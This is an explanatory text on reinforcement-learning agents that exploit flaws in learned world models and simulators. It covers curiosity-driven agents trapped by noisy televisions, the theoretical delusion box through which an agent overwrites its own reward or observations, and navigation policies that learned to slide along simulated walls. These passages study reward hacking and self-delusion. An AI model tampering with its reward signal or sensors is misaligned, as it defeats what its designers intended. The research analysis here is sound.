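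The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and a policy that can adjust its action probabilities separately in each one. A neural network with far fewer weights than the game has states cannot do that. It may still exploit its model, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### A team game with ten heroes

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) measured the loss by experiment. In the game, two teams of five heroes, radiant and dire, fight along three lanes lined with defensive towers. A team wins by destroying the other's main building, and a game that reaches 6,000 time steps, or ticks, counts as not won.

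The world model works with the game's state instead of images. It has 0.66 million weights and predicts the position, health and other properties of all 206 units on the map, while a few hand-written rules handle events such as the arrival of new units. The policy controlled one team and played against PufferNet, a policy that comes with the game. It trained entirely in episodes generated by the world model, which were eventually 1,400 ticks long. Real games were used to collect data for the model and to test the policies, but never to update the policy's weights directly.

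At first, an agent trained only in the dream won none of 300 real games. Longer episodes and a large reward for winning raised the win rate to 1.3%, and more computing power raised it to 5.7%. The largest jump, to 33.7%, came when Kieto halved the reward for experience points, which were too easy to earn in the dream, and added rewards for progress such as damaging towers. Regular retraining of the world model raised the rate to 53.0%. Removing the penalty for dying and keeping the policy close to a tested one raised it to 70.2%, or 421 wins in 600 games. Each figure comes from a separate run, so the differences only roughly indicate how much each change contributed.

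The dream-trained policy won only as radiant, but PufferNet also never won as dire when it played against itself. As radiant, PufferNet won all 300 of its games in an average of about 2,270 ticks, while the dream-trained policy needed about 5,540. A policy trained in a learned model could therefore win most games from the stronger side, though PufferNet was still the better player.

#### The collapse

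Before the final changes, longer training undid what the policy had learned. In two runs with very different learning rates, it reached about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, even though the world model was already learning from the policy's latest games.

Training seemed to be going well inside the dream. Kieto checked whether any measurement taken there tracked the real win rate. The correlation with real wins was 0.23 for dream reward, 0.29 for experience points, 0.16 for deaths and −0.10 for towers. In the real games, the correlation with wins was 0.84 for kills and 0.82 for deaths, and both kills and deaths fell as the policy got worse.

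The policy was learning to stop fighting, because a hero that avoids fights avoids the penalty for dying and the dream gave it too many experience points for staying safe. In the real game, the same behavior led to long games that the policy did not win. Dream reward could not reveal the problem, because the errors in the dream that encouraged this behavior also raised the policy's score.

In a separate comparison, removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and keeping the policy close to its starting point prevented it. Kieto ran each version only once, but the difference fits the explanation. Removing the penalty took away one reason to avoid fights, but the excess experience points remained.

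#### Retraining on the policy's own games

The retraining followed Dyna, a scheme Richard Sutton introduced around 1990. In Dyna, an agent acts in the real environment, a model learns from the results, and the agent also practices in the model. Kieto ran these steps in parallel. One program played the newest policy in real games. Another retrained the world model, drawing a quarter of each batch from the hundred most recent games. A third trained the policy in the latest model, and a fourth tested every new policy in 60 real games per side.

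Retraining mattered because the original model had learned from other players' games, including those of PufferNet, scripted bots and random play. On games like those, 71% of the tower falls it predicted took place, and the total number it predicted was about right. On the final policy's games, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and 29% of the predicted falls took place. Its errors in predicting the heroes' and towers' health after 200 ticks were larger than if it had assumed no change.

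After retraining, the model predicted 1.16 times the real number of tower falls, and 52% of the predictions were correct. Its error in the heroes' positions fell from 22.8 map cells to 9.7. To test whether these changes improved training, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained the same starting policy separately in each. The policy won 49.0% of real games after training in the old model and 58.2% after training in the new one, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 14.7).

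Targeted data may make such repairs easier. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* reports that collecting data where a model seemed likely to fail let it adapt to entirely new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a similar loop for robot policies, in which a video model learns from each updated policy's rollouts.

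#### Anchoring the policy to a tested one

The anchor was the policy with the best results in real games so far. During training, Kieto added the following penalty:

0.3 × KL(π_anchor ‖ π)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In this form, the penalty is large when the new policy gives a low probability to actions that the anchor often takes. A policy that stopped making the attacks that had won real games would therefore be penalized, even if the change earned more reward in the learned copy of the game.

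A promising new policy had to play 300 further games on each side, and it replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more as Radiant. The anchor changed four times in 69 updates, and the final run never had to go back to an earlier policy. Each anchor had performed well in the real game, so training in the learned copy could move the next policy only a limited distance from one that worked.

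Choosing a policy by its results in real games also biases those results upward. One early policy won 45% of the games used to choose it, but only 34% of 300 games set aside for the final report. The final policy won 74% and 70%, respectively. Kieto could remove this bias by playing new real games, whereas new rollouts in the learned model would have repeated the model's errors.

#### What the policy learned and what it cost

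The final policy's strengths and weaknesses resembled the world model's. Even after retraining, the dream contained only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the dream. In real games, the policy used a stun before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for PufferNet, and its heroes died 3.3 times for every kill. Towers fell in the dream at nearly the real rate, and the policy destroyed about ten per game, compared with PufferNet's six.

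Kieto infers that the policy could become good only at the parts of the game that the model represented well. This is plausible, but the policy already played much the same way before the retraining loop began. A better test would be to make the model simulate stuns more accurately and see whether the policy starts to use them.

The project used about 46,000 real games, about 38,000 of them to test and select policies. On a robot, 46,000 five-minute trials would take about 160 days of continuous running. Kieto does not claim that the method saves real data, and suggests that kills and deaths from a few games per update could replace most of the tests. The results come from a single opponent and one run of each version of the loop, so it is unclear how well they would carry over to another game.

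### Short rollouts from real states

Most successful methods stop each imagined rollout after a few steps, which gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) developed one such method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), in *When to Trust Your Model*. The agent stores every state it meets in the real environment, and MBPO runs the current policy in the model for k steps from many of these states. The policy learns from these short rollouts while the agent continues to gather real data and retrain the model. With k = 1, MBPO is close to the original form of Dyna.

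Rollouts that start from stored states can be shorter than the task itself. A walking task may last 1,000 steps, but the model never has to predict that many in a row. Real data cover the early part of the task, and imagined data show what the new policy would do next.

The disadvantage is that an older policy visited the stored states, and the new one might go elsewhere. Janner and colleagues weigh this against the model's errors. Their bound, in simplified form, is

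J_world(π) ≥ J_short(π) − 2r_max/(1 − γ) × [ γᵏ ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m ]

Here J_short is the return estimated with the short rollouts, and r_max is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error on the states that the new policy visits. Longer rollouts reduce the first term in the brackets and increase the second. It follows that another step improves the bound only while

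γᵏ ε_π > ε_m

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the policy has changed by 0.05 and the model's error is 0.045, the best rollout length is 11 steps. If the model's error is instead more than 0.05, it is better, according to the bound, not to use the model at all.

An earlier version of the analysis always ruled out the method. It cautiously assumed that the model's error would grow by twice the change in the policy, which made the error larger than the change in every case. Janner and colleagues then measured the growth and found that it was slower, especially for models trained on more data, which supported using the method.

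The MBPO experiments used simulated bodies, with a standard physics simulator as the real environment. On a four-legged body called Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and by 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

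Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. On Hopper, the model's predicted returns closely followed the real ones. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas an exploited model would overestimate it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such training often uses 5 to 20 imagined steps for each real one, but still needs real data to limit the model's bias.

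Planners can also use short predictions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that predicts a few steps ahead, takes one action, observes the result and plans again. When it had to swing up a two-part pendulum, its predicted returns stayed close to its actual returns. A prediction error can still lead to a bad action, but the next observation limits how far the plan drifts from the real state.

### The Dreamer agents

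Dreamer is a series of agents that learn mainly from imagined experience. Most versions imagine 15 to 20 steps from a real state, and a second network estimates later rewards. The third version, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of easier tasks. Human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The Dreamer agents trained on the game kept collecting real experience as they learned, and all of them found diamonds within 100 million steps.

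The method has also worked on physical robots. The four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk within an hour used a version called DayDreamer. *Physical AI* explains that DayDreamer keeps retraining its world model on what happens when the robot runs the latest policy, so it can learn from the policy's mistakes in the real world.

Dreamer 4 trained without that correction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft and did not let it play the game itself during training. It first learned to predict the recorded video and imitate the players, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its world model.

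Several design choices limited exploitation. Each imagined rollout began from a recorded situation, and a penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy that had learned only by imitation:

0.3 × KL(π ‖ π_prior)

This version reverses both the order of the two policies in Kieto's penalty and its emphasis. It penalizes actions that the imitation policy would rarely take, which discourages the agent from trying strange moves that work only in the model. The learning rule also depends only on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, so a greatly overestimated reward gets no extra weight.

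Half the recordings used to train the policy showed players completing one of the tasks. A world model trained on the same recordings might have learned that attempts usually succeed, so Hafner and colleagues trained its predictions on recordings they had not selected for success.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour test games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. An imitation agent built on a large vision-language model made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better than its own imitation policy, with larger gains on harder items. Practice in the model had therefore improved its play in the real game.

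A person tested the world model itself by trying to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model that Hafner and colleagues tested. In that earlier model, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model handled building correctly, but its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed. An agent that never plays the real game during training cannot discover such errors.

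## Agents that choose a screen or altered sensor input over the world

Dreamer 4's designers trained it in a faulty copy of Minecraft. An agent acting in its real environment can also create artificial input for itself, like the robot arm that holds a photograph in front of its camera. This can happen when the agent's reward depends on its sensor readings and something within reach can produce the rewarded readings. A television is enough for an agent that is rewarded for being surprised. Most other agents would need a device that rewrites their observations.

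### A reward for prediction error

Many tasks give no reward until the end. An agent that wanders through a maze at random may never reach the exit, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what they would see next:

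r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current image, a is the action and x′ is the next image. The network φ reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers, called features. A second network learns to predict the next features, and p is the probability it assigned to the actual next features. When the next image is fully expected, p is 1 and the agent gets no reward. Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, which is equivalent if prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

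Agents trained only on this reward outscored random play in 70 to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on the features. They also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

### The television in the maze

One test used a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right, or stand still. When its only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, it did not find the goal in any trial. With the curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

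Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They tested two kinds of features, each with and without the television. Random features come from a network that keeps its random starting weights. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to work out which action the agent took from the images before and after it. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

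Inverse-dynamics features should leave out anything the agent cannot affect, such as a television playing by itself. They probably failed here because the agent held the remote control. A sudden new picture helps identify the action that caused it, so training favors features that include the picture.

Random pictures keep yielding reward because the agent cannot learn to predict them. Suppose the television has 32 equally likely channels. The best prediction gives each one a probability of 1/32, so every press of the remote gives a reward of log₂ 32, or 5 bits, however long the agent has watched. A familiar wall that the network predicts with a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.014 bits. A new room gives a large reward at first, but less with every visit, and the agent may have to cross several familiar rooms to reach the next new one.

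Pictures that aren't truly random produce the same lasting errors if the network is too small to learn their pattern or the agent cannot see what causes them. Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in their games, so they built one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, later identified a natural one in Bank Heist, an Atari game about robbing banks in a set of mazes. The banks move to random places whenever the getaway car moves from one maze to another. A curious agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not time. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it explored less and less of the maze.

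### Subtracting the noise

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is noise and leave that part out of the reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a network with two outputs, a prediction of each number in the next observation and an estimate of how much that number varies at random. The reward is

r = (1/D) Σ [ (s − ŝ)² − ησ̂² ]

The sum runs over the D numbers in the observation. For each one, s is the actual value, ŝ is the prediction, σ̂² is the estimated variance and η sets how much of the variance to subtract. If a pixel of static has a variance of 0.25, the best prediction still has an average squared error of 0.25, and the reward is zero when η is 1. An equally large error in a new room, where the estimated variance is only 0.05, gives a reward of 0.20. The training rule penalizes large variance estimates, so the network cannot assign a high variance to everything without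 penalty.

In a grid world of four or six rooms, one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. An agent with the plain prediction-error reward visited far fewer places as a result, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the noise-subtracting agent did better than all the alternatives when an extra action showed random photographs, but two of the alternatives did better than it without the photographs.

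Random network distillation trains a network to copy the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent for the copying error. The second network always gives the same output for the same image, so the error on any one image can eventually disappear. This makes the agent less likely to get stuck watching a television with a few channels, but it can still get stuck if the television shows a huge number of different pictures.

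The subtraction depends on an accurate variance estimate, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that these estimates are less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent most needs them. If the network treats something learnable as noise, the agent loses its incentive to explore it and may never collect the data needed to correct the error, much as in the hot stove effect.

### Rewarding learning progress

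Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different remedy in 1991, which was to reward a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version for neural networks:

r = E[ε_old] − ε_new

Here ε is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error. The agent updates its prediction network at regular intervals, and a second network learns the previous version's typical error in each situation. If the mean squared error in a corridor halves after an update, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The error on static stays the same on average, so the agent gets no reward for watching it.

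Hou and colleagues tested this on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. Some of their results, averaged over five runs:

| Intrinsic reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
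| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added. Its lead over disagreement among models could be chance, because the runs varied widely, and without noise four of its rivals covered more than it did. Noise subtraction did poorly, although noise had barely affected it in its developers' grid world. This suggests that the rankings depend a good deal on the task and tuning.

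Neither remedy gives the agent a reason to favor the world over a screen. Films on a television are partly predictable, so an agent rewarded for learning progress would have reason to keep watching as long as its predictions improved.

An agent can also explore without any bonus for novelty. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied one such method in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The agent learns a numerical representation of each place and moves toward places whose representations resemble the goal's. As it visits places without finding the goal, their representations gradually become less like the goal's, so the agent goes elsewhere.

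They compared this method with random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus for novelty, in a maze of four rooms. In one room, the agent's observation included an extra number, standing in for a television, that changed at random at every step and that the agent could not influence. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the goal-directed agent, even after it had found the goal. The effect on success was smaller. The novelty-seeking agent's success rate fell by about 11% from 90%, and the goal-directed agent's by about 8% from 98%. The two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference.

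### The delusion box

A television can attract only an agent that seeks unpredictable input. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a device, the delusion box, that could serve almost any objective. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box, which turns the world's output into what the agent observes. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

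Ring and Orseau ask whether four idealized agents, which differ in what they count as utility, would use the box. Each agent considers every computer program that could be its environment, gives each program a prior probability, discards the programs that contradict its observations, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could do this. Ring and Orseau also assume that each agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

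The **reward-seeking agent** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

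P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be more than two-thirds sure. It can overwrite only its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it still sees the world.

The **goal-seeking agent** gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is a camera image of a box on its mark, and pushing the box there takes ten steps. If the agent assigns probability P to the delusion box producing that image in one step, faking it is worth at least P/2, while the real push is worth 1/2¹⁰. The agent therefore fakes the image if P is above 1/512. If it could reach the goal just as fast in the world, it would gain nothing from the delusion box.

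The **prediction-seeking agent** scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent needs about log₂(1/ρ) mistakes to identify an environment with prior probability ρ. Suppose the true world has a prior of 1/1,024, and all worlds with a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/16. The agent then needs about ten mistakes to learn how its world works but only about four to learn that it contains a box. It can then program the box to show the same thing forever and never make another mistake. Unlike the reward-seeking agent, it has to replace everything it sees, so it can no longer observe the world outside the box.

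The **knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many environments as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior of the environments that fit its history h. In the same example, the agent can learn that the box works from observations it wrote itself, but these fit every world with a box equally well, so they cannot bring ρ(h) below 1/16. Looking at the world can bring ρ(h) down toward 1/1,024. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may try the box but will not keep using it.

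The other three agents get utility from receiving a certain kind of input, and the box can produce any input. Knowledge, however, depends on where the input came from, because an observation can rule out a possible world only if that world would have produced a different one.

An agent that chooses actions to make its input as unpredictable as possible learns well in a deterministic environment, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts it when the environment contains real randomness. Such an agent avoids a delusion box, which would let it control its own input, but could get stuck watching random static on a television. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser program that runs scaled-down versions of such agents in a grid world, the entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch a source of noise, while an agent that sought information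 about which environment it was in kept exploring.

### The dark room

The prediction-seeking agent resembles a creature described in an older debate about the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others hold that living things act to minimize surprise. Critics replied that a creature that did this should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising. The noisy television is the opposite case, because the agent there seeks surprise and finds an endless supply.

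In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Most animals have evolved to expect food, warmth and a varied environment, so a dark room would surprise them and they would leave, and only a creature adapted to dark rooms would stay.

The answer is reasonable for animals, but much of the explanation then depends on the creature's built-in expectations. Ring and Orseau's agent has no such expectations about its own condition. Its prior can favor simple environments, and constant darkness is about as simple as input can be.

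### Utility defined over a model of the world

Ring and Orseau label their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2012) objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He still takes the problem seriously and traces it to utilities that the agents compute directly from their observations.

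The proposed alternative has two steps. The agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here q is the learned model, h is the history of actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner judges how they are from a mental picture of the house, and a film about happy dogs would not change that judgment. Likewise, if a photograph were placed in front of a robot arm's camera, a good model would still represent the box as unmoved.

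In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent can see the switch and earns a point whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent leaves its sensors alone because their information helps it choose well.

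An agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world has no incentive to keep observing it. The designers also have to describe what they value in terms that the agent can match to something in its learned model, and the match may fail. Hibbard gives two examples of such agents avoiding self-delusion, but no general proof. There is a proof, under certain assumptions, that an agent would not rewrite its own utility function, which rules out one way it could come to delude itself.

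The approach also depends on an accurate model, and learned models contain errors that optimizers exploit. Hibbard acknowledges this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and argues that an agent with such a bad model would have more basic problems than self-delusion. That is fair for large errors, but a small error that makes a worthless state look valuable could still mislead an otherwise competent agent.

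### Which of these traps have caught a working agent

Researchers have run agents in front of noisy televisions many times and measured how much progress the agents lost. The researchers built most of these traps themselves, usually by adding an action to an existing game, so the experiments show that curious agents are vulnerable but not how often they would meet such a trap. Bank Heist is evidence that some environments already contain one. The mazes and games were all as artificial as the televisions, so none of the experiments tested a choice between a simulation and the physical world.

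The delusion box argument rests mainly on reasoning about agents that nobody can build. It identifies what each objective favors when an agent knows about the box and can program it freely. A trained policy would first have to find such a device by chance, then use it often enough for the extra reward to change its behavior. *AIXIjs* includes a simple version, a tile that lets the agent overwrite its reward signal, but stepping on a tile is much easier to discover and do than most ways of tampering with a real sensor.

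None of these agents prefers simulation as such. A television stuck on one picture would stop yielding reward after a few looks, and the curious agent would move on, whereas leaves moving in the wind might hold its attention as well as static does. Similarly, if the world already gave the reward-seeking agent the full reward at every step, r̄ would be 1 and the threshold 1/(2 − r̄) would also be 1, so no degree of confidence in the box would give the agent a reason to switch.

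## Indoor robots that learned to slide along simulated walls

The curious agents never left their mazes, but navigation researchers need to know whether a policy will work in a physical room. They mostly train and compare policies in simulated buildings. The 2019 AI Habitat Challenge, for example, ranked its entries entirely in a simulator called Habitat. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a ranking would hold on a real robot.

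### Nine models in a room and its copy

At every step, the policy received a camera image and the distance and direction to a goal. It could move forward 25 centimeters, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. A run succeeded if the policy stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal and failed if it took more than 200 steps. Kadian and colleagues also allowed at most 40 collisions per run, to protect the robot.

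The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine about 60 centimeters tall. Position estimates from its wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimeters, twice the margin for success, so the team added a laser scanner that reduced the error to about 7 centimeters.

The test room measured 6.5 by 10 meters. The team arranged cardboard boxes in it in three layouts, from easy to hard, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. The simulated and real runs therefore had the same obstacles, starting points and goals. When the team degraded the scans by deleting 5% of the triangles in their surfaces, the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23%.

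The nine policies, which Kadian and colleagues call models, had the same basic network design. Each trained for 500 million steps in scans of 72 other buildings. Some used color images, some used measured depth, and some used depth that another network had estimated from color images. Their training simulators also differed in how they handled collisions and how much random error they added to movements. Each model drove five routes three times in each arrangement, for 45 real runs per model and 405 in all. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulator needed less than a minute to evaluate a model.

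### How an agent gains by hitting a wall

When an agent in Habitat moves forward into a wall at an angle, the simulator slides it along the surface instead of stopping it. If the wall cancels only the part of the motion that points into it, a 25-centimeter step at 30 degrees to the wall still carries the agent about 22 centimeters along it. The agent can get closer to the goal this way without the extra steps needed to turn away, so over many runs a policy can learn to drive into walls and slide around corners.

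On the real robot, a bump sensor forces a stop on contact. The same command leaves the robot in place with almost the same camera image as before, so the policy may well choose to go forward again.

Sliding also distorted the measure of efficiency. SPL, short for success weighted by path length, is 0 for a failed run. For a successful one it is

SPL = ℓ* / max(ℓ, ℓ*)

where ℓ* is the length of the shortest possible route and ℓ is the length of the route taken. An agent that drives six meters when five would do scores 0.83. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end. When an agent slid around a corner, that line cut through the obstacle, so the recorded route could be shorter than any route a robot could drive.

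Sliding was a deliberate feature, common in simulators and game engines, that makes a simulated character easier for a person to steer. Policies exploited it much as the Doom agent exploited its learned model, although people had written this simulator by hand.

### The correlation between simulated and real scores

Kadian and colleagues measured agreement with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores:

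SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Here sᵢ is model i's score in simulation, rᵢ is its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models. A value of 1 means that the points (sᵢ, rᵢ) lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores barely help predict the real ones.

The following example uses invented success rates for four models on a real robot and in two simulators:

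| Model | Real robot | Forgiving simulator | Strict simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 94% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 96% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In the forgiving simulator, the models differ from their average of 95 by −5, −1, +1 and +5. In reality, they differ from their average of 50 by −10, +30, −30 and +10. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the products gives 50 − 30 − 30 + 50 = 40. Dividing this by √(52 × 2,000), or about 322, gives a correlation of 0.12. The same calculation for the strict simulator gives 1,200/1,414, or 0.85, even though that simulator still puts A and C in the wrong order.

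The challenge's settings produced results similar to those from the forgiving simulator. Eight of the nine models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Ranking the models by simulated SPL put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the settings with the highest correlation, trying sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random movement error. With no sliding and no movement error, the best combination, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. The challenge had not used movement error either, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. Adding error did not help, perhaps because the error model, which came from earlier motion-capture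 measurements, did not match conditions in the test room.

With only nine models, a standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Kadian and colleagues also used the same real runs to choose the settings and to report the improvement, so the correlation might be weaker for new models in another room.

### True scores and correct rankings

If a third simulator gave the four invented models success rates of 70, 90, 60 and 80%, the correlation would be exactly 1 and the ranking would be correct, but every score would be 10 to 40 points too high. An engineer could safely use it to pick model B for the robot. But B would fail one run in ten in simulation and one in five in reality, a difference that could matter a lot to someone deciding whether the robot can work without supervision.

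Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether improvements in simulated performance carry over to the robot, and less by how realistic it looks. That is sensible for comparing methods. Their corrected simulator also gave fairly accurate scores for most models. Simulated SPL was within 0.04 of the real value for the six models that used color images or measured depth, but 0.08 to 0.16 too low for the three that used estimated depth, enough to reverse a close comparison between the two groups.

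A high correlation also applies only to the models used to compute it. If researchers kept training policies in the corrected simulator, the policies might learn to exploit another flaw, which the old correlation would not reveal.

Sliding had a less clear effect when it was allowed in training than when it was allowed in testing. Three of the nine models had trained with sliding on, and in the real room their SPL was 0.58 to 0.64, in the middle of the range for the other six. Perhaps a room with a few boxes gave them little opportunity to slide. In simulated homes and offices with more obstacles, switching off sliding lowered the SPL of these three models by 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for the others.

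### The default setting that stayed on

Habitat still allows sliding by default, so researchers have to switch it off themselves. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked six published codebases and found that five had switched it off. The exception was FGPrompt, a method for finding the place where a given photograph was taken. They ran its code to confirm that sliding was on in both training and testing.

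FGPrompt had attracted interest because its small network learned to see and navigate through reinforcement learning alone. Its reported success rate was 92%, compared with 94% for DEBiT, a larger system whose vision network had first learned to estimate the relative position of two cameras from their images. This suggested that the extra visual training might be unnecessary.

Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under the same conditions. With sliding, the FGPrompt design succeeded in 83.6% of runs and DEBiT in 90.5%. Without sliding, the rates were 31.7% and 81.7%. The gap widened from 7 points to 50, which largely eliminated the case for doing without the extra visual training.

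They also found that sliding could help an agent learn. When they trained the FGPrompt design with sliding and tested it without, it succeeded in 54.6% of runs, compared with 31.7% when trained without sliding. Further training without sliding raised the rate to 65.7%. Their explanation is that an agent early in training keeps getting stuck if it stops at every wall, so it rarely sees the goal and gets little practice at recognizing it. DEBiT, whose vision network already had that skill, did worse after training with sliding, at 59.5%. These tests, all run in simulation, suggest that starting training in an unrealistic simulator can help even when the simulator is poorly suited to comparing results.

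### Simulated benchmarks for robot arms

The same question now arises for vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a result much like the Habitat one. Nearly all the policies they tested scored between 90 and 95% on LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, but the same policies ranged from poor to very good on real robots.

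Their alternative was to film a real scene for a few minutes and turn the video into a simulated copy. In six such scenes, with 20 real rollouts per policy in each, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and never fell below 0.81. They first had to train the policies briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so that small visual differences would not disrupt the policies' behavior. Without that training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much training lowered it again.

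Another approach is to build many varied tasks and test whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on real robots. In *RoboLab*, a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) created 120 tabletop tasks and ran each policy ten times on each. The tasks were hard enough to separate the policies, and the best one succeeded in only 28% of its runs. The researchers compared four of the policies with their ratings in RoboArena, a network of laboratories that runs blind comparisons on real robots. The two rankings were identical, so the Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, was 1.00. The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, was 0.68. Four policies can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the real one about 4% of the time.

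*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the results of 752 real RoboArena tasks in which a robot had to pick up an object. The correlation for opening and closing things was also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. Researchers have also begun to use video models as evaluators, and *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena across eight policies.

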